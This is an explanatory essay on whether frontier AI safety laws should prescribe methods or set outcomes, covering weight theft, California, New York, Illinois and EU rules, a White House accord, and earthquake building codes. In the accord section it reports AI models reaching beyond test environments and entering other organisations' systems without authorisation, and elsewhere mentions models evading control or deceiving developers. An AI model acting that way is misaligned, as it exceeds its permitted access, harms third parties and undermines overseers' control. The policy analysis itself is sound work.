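# Prescriptive rules or performance targets for frontier AI safety requirements

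## What is the difference between requiring a method and requiring an outcome?

A safety law can require a company to take specific steps, or it can require a result and let the company decide how to achieve it. Building codes in earthquake-prone areas have long prescribed construction details, and they later added objectives for how a whole building should perform in strong shaking. Legislators now face the same choice for the most capable AI systems, with far less experience of how those systems fail.

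A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The same model may write software, explain a contract and help plan a laboratory experiment, and its developer (the company that trains it) does not choose each of these abilities in advance. Dangerous abilities can emerge in training unintentionally and unpredictably (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, *From Principles to Rules*, 2024). Developers therefore rely on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find and exploit a weakness in a computer network. A low score does not prove that a model lacks an ability, because better prompts, software tools or further training can bring out abilities that the model did not show without them. A safeguard is a measure that prevents or limits harm from a model, such as monitoring for misuse or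 protection against theft. Developers use evaluations to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they must add safeguards or stop.

A law could simply require frontier AI to be safe and secure, but that would leave open what a developer has to do and what evidence an official should accept that the developer has done it. Schuett and colleagues list more specific requirements, including risk assessments, security measures, ceilings on risk, outside audits and disclosure. A law requires a method if it orders a developer to run an evaluation before release, because the developer complies by running the test, whatever the score. It requires an outcome if it forbids the release of any model that scores above a set level. Expert advice so far leans towards methods. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*,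 the International AI Safety Report 2026 highlights threat modelling, capability evaluations and incident reporting, which are all things to do rather than levels of safety to reach.

The choice determines how much the regulator has to know before it writes the rule and how hard verification will be, meaning how hard it will be to show someone other than the firm that the firm has met the requirement.

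### Two distinctions and four designs

Labels for kinds of regulation have multiplied for decades, and many overlap. The US pipeline safety regulator asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, to study how agencies should choose among regulatory designs when the accidents they fear are rare and catastrophic. The study committee drew two distinctions in *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018).

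A means-based rule requires an action, such as installing a particular type of valve or inspecting equipment at set intervals. An ends-based rule requires a result, such as keeping a factory's emissions below a limit. A single rule can contain both, as when a regulator requires workers to wear protective equipment (a means) that has passed tests for fire and impact resistance (an end).

The other distinction is between micro-level rules, which address one contributor to the harm that prompted them, and macro-level rules, which address the ultimate problem as a whole. US car safety rules are micro-level. Hundreds of federal standards cover lighting, braking, stability and occupant protection, and each addresses one factor in road deaths. The agency that sets those standards uses a macro-level rule for fuel economy. It requires each carmaker to reach an average across its fleet, without regulating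 engine size, weight or aerodynamics.

Combining the two distinctions gives four designs. The last column of the table shows how each applies to the theft of a model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model.

| Design | National Academies term | Example from another industry | Applied to the theft of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive requirement | Micro-means | Build the pipeline from a specified grade of steel | Require a hardware security key for every login that can reach the weights |
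| Performance target | Micro-ends | Show that all occupants can leave a building within a set time | Withstand a hired attack team for a set period |
| Safety plan requirement | Macro-means | Analyse threats, run a safety programme, revise it at intervals | Analyse how a thief could take the weights, write a security plan, follow it and submit to audits |
| General duty | Macro-ends | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards | Pay for the harm if someone steals the weights |

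A safety plan requirement counts as a means because it commands actions: analysis, planning and checking. It counts as macro because those actions must cover every way the firm's operations could lead to disaster, and the firm chooses the particular precautions. A general duty can change behaviour in advance even though it contains no instructions and so looks least like regulation. For example, a building owner who expects to pay for injuries from falls will have cleaners put out wet floor signs without being ordered to.

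Real regulatory regimes mix the designs. Coglianese (2019), in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, reported on the committee's case studies of pipelines in the United States and Canada and of offshore oil in the United States and the North Sea. Regulators in every case used all four designs, and the North Sea's rules were about as dense as those in the United States, despite a different emphasis. A legislature can therefore choose a design for each requirement rather than one for the whole law. The committee also found little systematic evidence on how the designs compare in practice. The usual lists of their strengths and weaknesses rest mostly on reasoning and regulators' experience.

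### Four rules against the theft of a model

Weights make a good test case because the consequences of theft are serious. The research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who takes the finished weights avoids that cost and, by RAND's estimate at the time, could run the model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Safeguards that depend on the developer's own servers, such as monitoring and restrictions on use, would no longer apply. RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had already leaked and could not be recovered.

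Suppose the law requires a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. RAND includes such keys in the benchmark for the second of its five levels of security. An inspector can easily check compliance by looking at the account settings, trying to log in without a key, and reading the access records. It is harder for the regulator to work out beforehand that keys matter, and what else does. The RAND study describes 38 distinct routes to a model's weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study. A key blocks some of these routes but does little to stop a bribed employee who holds one. RAND also assumes that there are routes no defender has yet thought of, and gives examples of states using novel attacks for years or decades before anyone discovered them.

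If the regulator chose the wrong control, a developer that installs it has still complied, and the people harmed by a stolen model suffer for the regulator's mistake. This is a strong reason not to prescribe controls where regulators know less than firms, but whether they do can vary between parts of frontier AI safety. Schuett and colleagues think officials could write fairly specific security rules by borrowing from national security agencies, which have long experience of state attackers that many people in the AI industry lack. They think firms have the advantage in evaluations, because a developer's own staff know best how to draw out what their model can do.

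A rule could instead replace the key with a target. An elite outside team, well funded and with access to the system's design and code, attacks for ninety days and must fail to extract the weights. The developer can use keys, isolated servers or anything else that works. The regulator no longer has to know how to defend a data centre, but it does have to decide which attackers matter and design a test that represents them. The inspector checks the result and, if she is careful, the conditions behind it: who the attackers were, what they tried, and whether the developer excluded half its network from the test.

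RAND's benchmark for its third security level already includes an outside team much like this one, but only recommends that the developer arrange for it. A law that copied the recommendation would be a prescriptive requirement, and a developer could comply by hiring the team and filing the report, even if the team stole the weights. The law would be a performance target if it required that the team fail to steal them.

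The attack test is a proxy, something easy to measure that a rule uses in place of what matters. If the testers fail for ninety days, that is evidence about attackers with the same time and budget. RAND's fifth level concerns top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers, and no contractor can match their patience or ready-made tools. A developer that fails the test has to pay for another attempt. If the test was too easy, the public bears the consequences, as it did with the wrong choice of control, though here the error is in the measurement.

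A safety plan requirement makes the developer work out how someone could steal its weights, choose protections, write them down, carry them out and revise them, but doesn't specify particular controls or a test they must pass. A regulator can draft such a rule while knowing little about data centres, and can use it where nobody knows how to measure the result. But the regulator needs staff who can tell a thorough analysis from a superficial one. An auditor can quickly confirm that the plan exists and covers the required headings, and with more effort that employees follow it. To judge whether the plan would stop a serious thief, the auditor needs much of the expertise the regulator would have needed to prescribe the controls.

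Consistency is also a problem. RAND observes that organisations that define their own security needs can reach wildly different conclusions about what is enough. It sees little wrong with that when a firm risks mainly its own money, but objects when the loss would spread to society. That wider risk is the reason for regulating frontier models at all. A developer that follows a sincere but mistaken plan has still complied, even though outsiders bear most of the loss.

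Under a general duty, the law requires only that the developer pay if someone steals the weights. The regulator needs almost no technical knowledge in advance, and an inspector has nothing to check until after a theft. A court then has to establish what happened, what harm followed and how much of that harm the developer must pay for. In theory, this makes developers pay for their own wrong judgements, but the National Academies give several reasons why it may not work as well in practice. Managers may believe that an accident will never happen. Bankruptcy and insurance limit what a firm pays, and the gains from neglecting safety can exceed the penalty. The committee thought that penalties after the event may be unacceptable as the only control where the harm could be catastrophic.

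Theft is harder to notice than an oil spill. Most of the advanced intruders RAND describes stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. A developer that expects a theft to go unnoticed has little reason to fear liability for it.

All four versions treat the theft of weights as the ultimate problem, but theft is only one way for a dangerous capability to reach the wrong hands. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), US agencies say that six AI firms based in China extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models through large-scale distillation. Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one and does not require a copy of its weights, so a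 developer could comply with every rule in the table's last column and still lose much of what those rules protect. If the ultimate problem is dangerous capabilities reaching the wrong hands, even liability for stolen weights is a micro-level rule, because it covers only one path to harm. Legislators therefore have to define the ultimate problem before the terms micro and macro have a definite meaning.

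### What "performance-based" refers to

People who favour outcomes over methods usually call their preference performance-based regulation, but the phrase is ambiguous. The National Academies table of common labels lists it for both performance targets and safety plan requirements. The National Academies committee was called the Committee for a Study of Performance-Based Safety Regulation, although much of its work concerned management plans. A committee member and the study's director write in The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* that applying the phrase to management rules mislabels them.

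They have a good case. A safety plan requirement feels like an outcome rule because it leaves a firm free to choose its valves, locks and software. Yet it sets no level of safety that the firm must reach. It is also prescriptive in the ordinary sense, because the firm must carry out the analysis and write the plan, and cannot substitute another activity that it thinks would work better. A legislator who votes for a "performance-based" AI law may believe that it requires developers to achieve a certain degree of safety, when it only requires them to produce a plan and some evidence of following it. That may still be the best available rule, since, as the two writers note, a firm could hardly demonstrate that it had reduced the risk of a rare catastrophe.

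Writers on AI also blur this distinction. Schuett and colleagues report that scholars have used performance-based, outcome-based, goal-based and management-based regulation as other names for what the paper calls principle-based regulation, though some scholars see real differences among these. According to the paper, all of these labels refer to requirements that are less specific than detailed rules.

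### Specific rules and vague ones

A rule's specificity is separate from whether it requires a method or an outcome. Schuett and colleagues illustrate specificity with driving. A law can forbid driving over 70 miles per hour on a motorway, or it can require drivers to keep to a reasonable speed. The first version is more precise, but both govern how people drive rather than how many crashes are permitted.

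Required outcomes can also be specified loosely or tightly. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003) gives an example from railways. A loose standard would require the railway to keep trackside vegetation from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the driver's view, while a tight one would require the vegetation to remain "at least three feet away" from the track. The railway may cut, spray or graze under either standard. An inspector can check the tight standard with a tape measure, but checking the loose one takes judgement, which gives both the railway and the inspector more discretion.

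The weights example can take all of these forms. "Use appropriate access controls" is a vague method, and "use a hardware key for every login" is a precise one. "Keep the weights safe from serious attackers" is a vague outcome, and "this team must fail to steal the weights for ninety days" is a precise one. People debating AI regulation often compare a precise method with a vague outcome, then credit or blame the focus on outcomes for effects that come from the vagueness. Schuett and colleagues recommend that frontier AI regulation begin mostly with principles and grow more specific later. This advice is about precision, so a legislator who followed it would still have to choose between methods and outcomes.

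Requiring an outcome does not always leave a firm more freedom than requiring a method. Coglianese notes that if only one known technique can meet a target, the target gives no more flexibility than an order to use that technique. For example, requiring servers to pass an attack test that only physically isolated servers could survive would amount to requiring isolated servers. Coglianese and Nash describe a subtler case in nuclear power, where a regulator may set a broad safety goal for a whole plant but require the operator to show that it has met the goal using a prescribed modelling method. If the regulator must also approve the operator's computer simulation, the operator loses much of the flexibility that the broad goal would otherwise allow.

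The four designs also leave open who has to supply the proof. In the attack test, a law could require the developer to show before release that the team had failed, or it could let the developer release the model unless the regulator showed that an attack would succeed. The target is the same in both versions, but if nobody has run a good test, the developer can release the model only under the second.

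## What do frontier AI laws and commitments require today?

Frontier AI laws in the United States and the European Union mostly require developers to write their own safety plans and to report on how they carry them out and on anything that goes badly wrong. None of these laws requires a developer to prove to an official that a model is safe before releasing it. California, New York and Illinois have each passed such a law. The EU imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code spells out those duties. In September 2026, six companies signed a non-binding accord at the White House.

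### California's template

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a rough proxy for how dangerous the model may be. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", those whose corporate groups had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

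The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including its capability thresholds, the safeguards it applies in response, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased weights, and the risks of using its models internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

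This is almost purely a safety plan requirement. SB 53 does contain figures, but they determine which risks the developer's framework must address rather than setting a performance target. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading control. The developer decides what to do about these risks, and no clause forbids releasing a model that carries one.

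Most of the other duties are prescriptive disclosure requirements. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report giving the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. Employees who work on these risks are protected against retaliation, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns.

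A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. An inspector can easily check whether a developer met these deadlines, but the definition of an incident is narrow. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if it results in death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. A developer that discovers that a foreign state has copied its best model would not have to report the theft under this provision if nobody had yet been hurt.

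California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the minimum revenue for a company in this class. A developer commits a violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about risk or compliance, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. The last of these makes the framework binding. If a developer promises in its framework to withhold a model until an outside team has tried and failed to steal its weights, the state can enforce that promise as a performance target, even though the developer set the target and can later rewrite it.

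### What New York and Illinois add

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Pozza, Scott and White report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that it lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules. SB 53, by contrast, provides only for regulations that recognise equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. New York could therefore make its requirements more specific without passing another law, if the office's authority extends that far.

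The two laws are almost identical for now. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's ten topics nearly word for word, but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

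RAISE also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid their share of the office's costs. The statement must identify the company, its owners and its contacts but need not include anything about the safety of its models, so the provision works as a register rather than a licence.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent party to audit their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The penalties follow New York's, according to Davis Wright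 Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the attorney general enforces them.

The auditor must have demonstrated expertise in frontier model safety, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes the act. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of what it has published, and that the audit covers compliance with the act's framework requirements. Greenberg Traurig says it also covers the developer's internal controls. A developer with a weak plan could pass such an audit by following that plan.

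The duty to hire an auditor is itself a prescriptive requirement, and other governments may copy it. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, under which the government would license the organisations that audit large developers. It also describes a Virginia law that requires officials to study a similar scheme.

### The European Union's Act and Code

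The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". A model is in this class if its training used at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, or if the EU's AI Office designates it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that in May 2026 public estimates put three models above the American threshold and around fifteen more between the two thresholds.

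The Act also requires the developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattack. These duties have applied since August 2025. In August 2026, the European Commission, which acts through the AI Office, gained the power to fine developers who breach them. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

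The four duties are broadly worded, and a Code of Practice supplies the detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act binds companies either way. A signatory writes and updates a safety framework much like the ones the American states require, but covering more kinds of harm. CSIS gives the examples of large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights, which no US state law includes. The Code also requires outside evaluation of a model, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer cannot find suitable experts.

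The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The theft of a model's weights would most naturally count as a cybersecurity breach, so a signatory would have to report it within five days even if nobody had been hurt.

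### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence takes its name from the Trump administration's term for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment.
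2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord creates no regulatory requirement and carries no penalty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as formalising self-regulation and reports that President Trump called it "morally binding". The accord's text leaves open the possibility that governments will eventually turn the measures into law.

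One commitment in the first layer specifies a result, which nothing in the state laws does. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies said they would work to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The commitment followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached beyond their test environments, including four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. SB 53 might not require a developer to report such an intrusion. If nobody is hurt and the damage is modest, the intrusion counts as a critical safety incident only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit deception, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

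The accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to the steps listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

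Oddly, the auditors arrive a month before the standards they would need to check anything. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The standards are also internal to each company. The six companies agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards, but the December commitments, as reported, contain no shared text and set no minimum level for a company's standards.

The companies' commitment had also shifted from the result they promised in September to more of a process by December. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies announced a way to implement controls that "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", meant to prevent unexpected access to other systems. A company could put such monitoring in place on time and still have a model break into someone's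 network.

### Safety plans dominate

The table sorts the main duties into the four designs.

| Instrument | Prescriptive requirement | Performance target | Safety plan requirement | General duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower channel | None set by the state | Framework on ten topics, reviewed yearly | None |
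| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Transparency and incident reports, registration | None set by the state | Framework on the same ten topics | None |
| Illinois act (from January 2027) | Transparency reports and, from 2028, a yearly outside audit | None set by the state | Framework, updated yearly | None |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Model evaluations, incident reports, outside evaluation with exceptions | Adequate cybersecurity, with no set measure | Risk assessment and mitigation under a framework | None |
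| White House Accord (voluntary) | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | No unintended hacking, with no set test | Internal controls and each company's own minimum standards | None |

All three state laws and the EU Code centre on a required safety plan, and most of their prescriptive duties exist to make the plan visible or to show whether the company follows it. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and found that all nine call for writing a safety framework, assessing risks, mitigating them, and publishing the framework.

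Developers had been writing such plans before any law required them. SB 53's findings describe published frameworks as an existing industry practice, which the law makes compulsory and more consistent. According to CSIS, the state bills that mirrored industry practice passed and the more demanding ones failed. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. SB 53 and RAISE both included a duty to use outside evaluators at some point, but legislators removed it before the final text.

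One qualification to the last column is that SB 53 and RAISE both preserve duties under other laws, so someone harmed by a frontier model can still bring an ordinary negligence claim. Neither law strengthens that claim, and RAISE expressly gives injured people no new right to sue.

### Does any law require safety practices to be good enough?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants mandatory federal standards, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (August 2026) that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to "adequately address the risks". ARI thinks this is the most important requirement.

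SB 53 and RAISE use the word "adequacy" only in the list of topics that a developer's framework must cover. The framework must describe how the developer reviews the adequacy of its safeguards when it decides whether to release a model. The developer judges adequacy itself and gives the state a description of how it does so. Neither law lists having a poor framework as a violation.

An attorney general might challenge weak safeguards in two other ways. First, both laws define a framework as a set of protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a state could argue that an empty document is not a framework. That argument might work against a sham, but probably not against a sincere plan that falls short. Second, the ban on false statements would stop a developer from advertising safeguards that it knows do not work. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that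 were reasonable at the time, so a developer that is honest about weak safeguards would not violate it.

The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version drops that prohibition. SB 53's statement of legislative intent says that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the statement does not legally require them to do so.

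ARI's claim is too strong if it covers Europe, though ARI was writing about American federal policy and may not have meant it to. The EU Act requires developers to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and to mitigate systemic risks as well as plan for them. The Commission can order a developer to add safeguards if its own evaluation of a model raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. It can also restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn. The Commission can therefore overrule a developer that considers its own practices sufficient, and nothing in the text of SB 53 or RAISE gives officials that power.

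The EU has not said how much risk is too much, though. Under the Code, a signatory defines and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, and proceeds with a model only if the risk meets them. This is stricter than SB 53, which requires thresholds and safeguards but doesn't require a developer to stop if the safeguards prove insufficient. "Adequate" and "acceptable" are vague outcomes, like the "reasonable speed" in the motorway law, and will stay vague until the AI Office or a court applies them to a particular model.

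In December 2026, the European Commission had been able to fine developers for only four months, and California's was the only one of the three state laws in force. The public will see little of what the states learn. California's first annual report on incidents is due from January 2027 and New York's from January 2028. Both will give only anonymised totals, and developers' assessments of the risks from internal use are exempt from public records requests.

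The US federal government has no frontier AI statute, but it has intervened more forcefully than SB 53 or RAISE provides for. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 it used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. According to ARI, the administration also asked OpenAI to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6. ARI calls the result a de facto licensing scheme and wants a clearly defined procedure for restricting a model.

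## Why did seismic codes add performance objectives to prescribed details?

None of the American frontier AI laws sets a level of safety that a model must reach. American building codes took a similar approach to earthquakes for most of the twentieth century, prescribing strengths and construction details but no measurable level of performance for the finished building. Engineers began writing performance objectives in earnest in the 1990s, after two California earthquakes in which the codes mostly kept people alive but owners still faced enormous repair bills. Those objectives now exist alongside the prescribed details, which still govern most buildings.

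### How a prescriptive seismic code works

When the ground jerks sideways, a building's frame has to drag the building's mass along with it, so a heavier building puts more force on its frame. The code turns this into a single sideways force. FEMA's *Earthquake-Resistant Design Concepts* (2010), the US disaster agency's guide to the recommended provisions behind American seismic codes, gives the formula:

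V = Cs × W

V is the total sideways force, W is the weight of the building and everything permanently attached to it, and Cs is a fraction that depends on the site and the type of structure. For a short, stiff building:

Cs = SDS ÷ (R ÷ I)

SDS measures the design shaking at the site as a multiple of gravity. R depends on ductility, a structure's ability to bend permanently without losing strength, and generally ranges from 1 for systems with none to 8 for the most ductile. I, the importance factor, is 1.0 for ordinary buildings and 1.5 for essential ones such as hospitals.

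Suppose an office building weighs 8,000 tons and stands where SDS is 1.0. If the structure had no ductility (R = 1), the engineer would design it for a sideways force of 8,000 tons. With a highly ductile steel frame (R = 8), the design force falls to 1,000 tons. For a hospital with the same weight and frame, it would be 1,500 tons. The engineer then spreads the force over the floors, giving more to the heavier and higher ones, and checks that every beam, column, brace and wall can carry its share.

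The reduction from 8,000 tons to 1,000 is safe only if the frame bends without breaking. In the design earthquake, parts of the office will yield and suffer permanent damage, which the code allows. Detailing rules are meant to keep that damage short of collapse. In a concrete column, for example, closely spaced steel hoops hold the concrete together after it cracks. The code also restricts irregular shapes, because the formula assumes that stiffness and weight are spread fairly evenly. A tall, open lobby can make the ground floor much less stiff than the floors above, and in the most demanding seismic categories the code bans extreme cases of this "soft storey".

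An official can check nearly all of this from drawings, calculations and site inspections, without predicting what the building would do in a real earthquake.

Engineers developed these rules largely by surveying the damage after each earthquake and changing the code where a type of construction had done badly. Modern Steel Construction (2011) recounts that in 1933 Californian engineers wrote a ban on unreinforced masonry in areas of strong shaking, because such buildings had collapsed in nearly every earthquake for a century. By 1970, according to FEMA, many West Coast engineers believed that their code would deliver superior performance. A year later, a magnitude 6.6 earthquake in the San Fernando Valley extensively damaged many modern buildings that complied with the code, and some collapsed.

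The damage to hospitals in that earthquake led to the first attempt to write performance into an American code. In *FEMA P58*, Hamburger, Rojahn and colleagues trace the importance factor to the 1976 Uniform Building Code, which introduced it in the expectation that stronger buildings would perform better. Engineers soon realised that extra strength alone did not reliably improve performance. The code still did not specify what condition a hospital should be in after an earthquake, or how strong an earthquake that requirement should cover.

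### Lives saved and buildings lost

*Performance-Based Earthquake Design*, by the structural engineer Poland, describes the older prescriptive rules as "silent about what they achieve". The rules did have a general aim, though. A 1990 commentary by the Structural Engineers Association of California, quoted in Wood's *Development of Performance-Based Seismic Design Procedures* (1997), gives it as preventing major failures and deaths. The commentary expressly excludes limiting damage, keeping buildings in use and making them easy to repair.

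Codes deliberately accepted some earthquake damage to keep building costs down. FEMA explains that engineers can build structures that withstand the most intense shaking with little damage, but at a much higher cost. A typical building lasts about 50 years, while even in the most dangerous parts of the United States, earthquakes that cause widespread damage are often a century or more apart. Building every structure to that standard would mean paying for protection that most would never need.

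Few people outside the profession knew about this bargain. Wood thinks the public may have assumed that a building designed to the code would withstand an earthquake as well as it withstands gravity. Engineers can predict gravity loads well. Construction also often loads a building more heavily than its occupants later will, so most buildings have passed a substantial test under gravity before anyone moves in, but they have not been tested by an earthquake.

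The 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake killed 63 people and caused almost $6.9 billion in damage, in 1994 dollars. The 1994 Northridge earthquake killed 57 and caused $20 billion in damage. Engineers counted many of the damaged buildings as successes because they had not collapsed, even when they weren't worth repairing. According to Poland, the public considered the damage unexpected, too expensive to repair and therefore unacceptable.

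Northridge also exposed some technical failures. The three-storey Northridge Meadows Apartments collapsed on a soft ground floor of a kind the code permitted, some new parking garages collapsed, and inspectors found broken welds in more than 100 steel-framed buildings. Better prescriptive rules could address such defects, but even perfect rules for preventing collapse would have left owners with damage they had not expected, because owners wanted a higher level of performance than collapse prevention.

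### The Vision 2000 grid

The Californian engineers' association (SEAOC) had formed a committee on the problem in 1992, and after Northridge it received state money to develop recommendations. Its report, *Performance based seismic engineering of buildings* (1995), usually called Vision 2000, matched four levels of shaking with four conditions a building should be in afterwards. Wood gives the version for an ordinary building, such as an office or a block of flats.

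| Level of shaking | Average interval | Chance of stronger shaking | Condition of an ordinary building afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 43 years | 50% in 30 years | Fully operational |
| Occasional | 72 years | 50% in 50 years | Operational |
| Rare | 475 years | 10% in 50 years | Life safety (damaged, but without endangering the people inside) |
| Very rare | 970 years | 10% in 100 years | Near collapse |

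Each row is a performance objective, the seismic codes' name for a performance target. An owner could choose a stricter set for a building that matters more to the community's recovery or would be expensive to lose.

The grid also made the engineers' trade-off explicit. An owner can see from the third row that, over 50 years, there is a one-in-ten chance of shaking stronger than the level at which the design is intended only to protect lives.

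The committee had defined the objectives before anyone had a dependable way to check whether a building met them. Two years later, Wood noted that engineers had not yet developed design procedures for them. Codes stated their requirements as forces, but damage usually depends on how far a building distorts. The available computer models were very sensitive to their inputs, and seismologists were still discovering geological faults.

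Vision 2000 also included a survey of almost 200 buildings near instruments that had recorded strong shaking. Poland reports that designing to a modern code made little difference to average structural performance, and that damage to non-structural parts did not correlate with age or code. The surveyors concentrated on damaged buildings, so they may have missed newer ones that came through well. The result still gave engineers reason to doubt that following newer rules would make performance predictable.

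### From old buildings to ASCE 41

Usable procedures came from work on existing buildings. In the 1980s, governments and companies began asking engineers how their older buildings would perform in an earthquake, and engineers had only the codes and their own judgement to rely on. A code for new construction is a poor guide to an old building, which may lack the prescribed details and still be safe enough. FEMA funded a set of guidelines, FEMA 273, published in 1997. These became a draft standard, FEMA 356, in 2000, and the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) published them as the standard ASCE 41 in 2006.

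An engineer using ASCE 41 first agrees on one or more objectives with the owner and the building official. Each objective pairs a level of shaking with a performance level, such as Immediate Occupancy, Life Safety or Collapse Prevention. The engineer then builds a computer model of the structure, subjects it to the chosen shaking, and compares the force and distortion in each component with tables of acceptable values. If a component exceeds those values, the engineer changes the design and repeats the analysis.

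The rules for new buildings gained numerical targets later. Hamburger and colleagues credit the commentary to the 2010 edition of ASCE 7, the standard that sets design loads for new buildings, with first stating the intended risk of failure. The targets concern the maximum considered earthquake, the very strong, site-specific shaking against which US codes judge the risk of collapse. FEMA lists the target chance of partial or total collapse in that shaking as about 10% for ordinary buildings, 6% for theatres, schools and large office towers, and 3% for hospitals and fire stations.

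These figures cover structural failure, so a building could meet its target and still be unusable for a year. The prescribed rules also may not achieve the stated target everywhere. A later FEMA study modelled four common structural systems in the most earthquake-prone regions. The probability of collapse rose with the strength of the maximum considered shaking, even though the rules required stronger buildings where that shaking was stronger.

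### Most buildings still follow the prescriptive route

Prescriptive rules remained the usual way to design buildings even after codes added performance objectives. Modern Steel Construction reported in 2011 that engineers designed nearly all buildings to these rules, and that in most cases nobody evaluated whether the structure could perform as the rules intended. In 2025, projects with typical budgets still relied on prescriptive requirements, according to *Functional Recovery of Buildings and Lifelines* from NIST, the federal measurement and standards institute.

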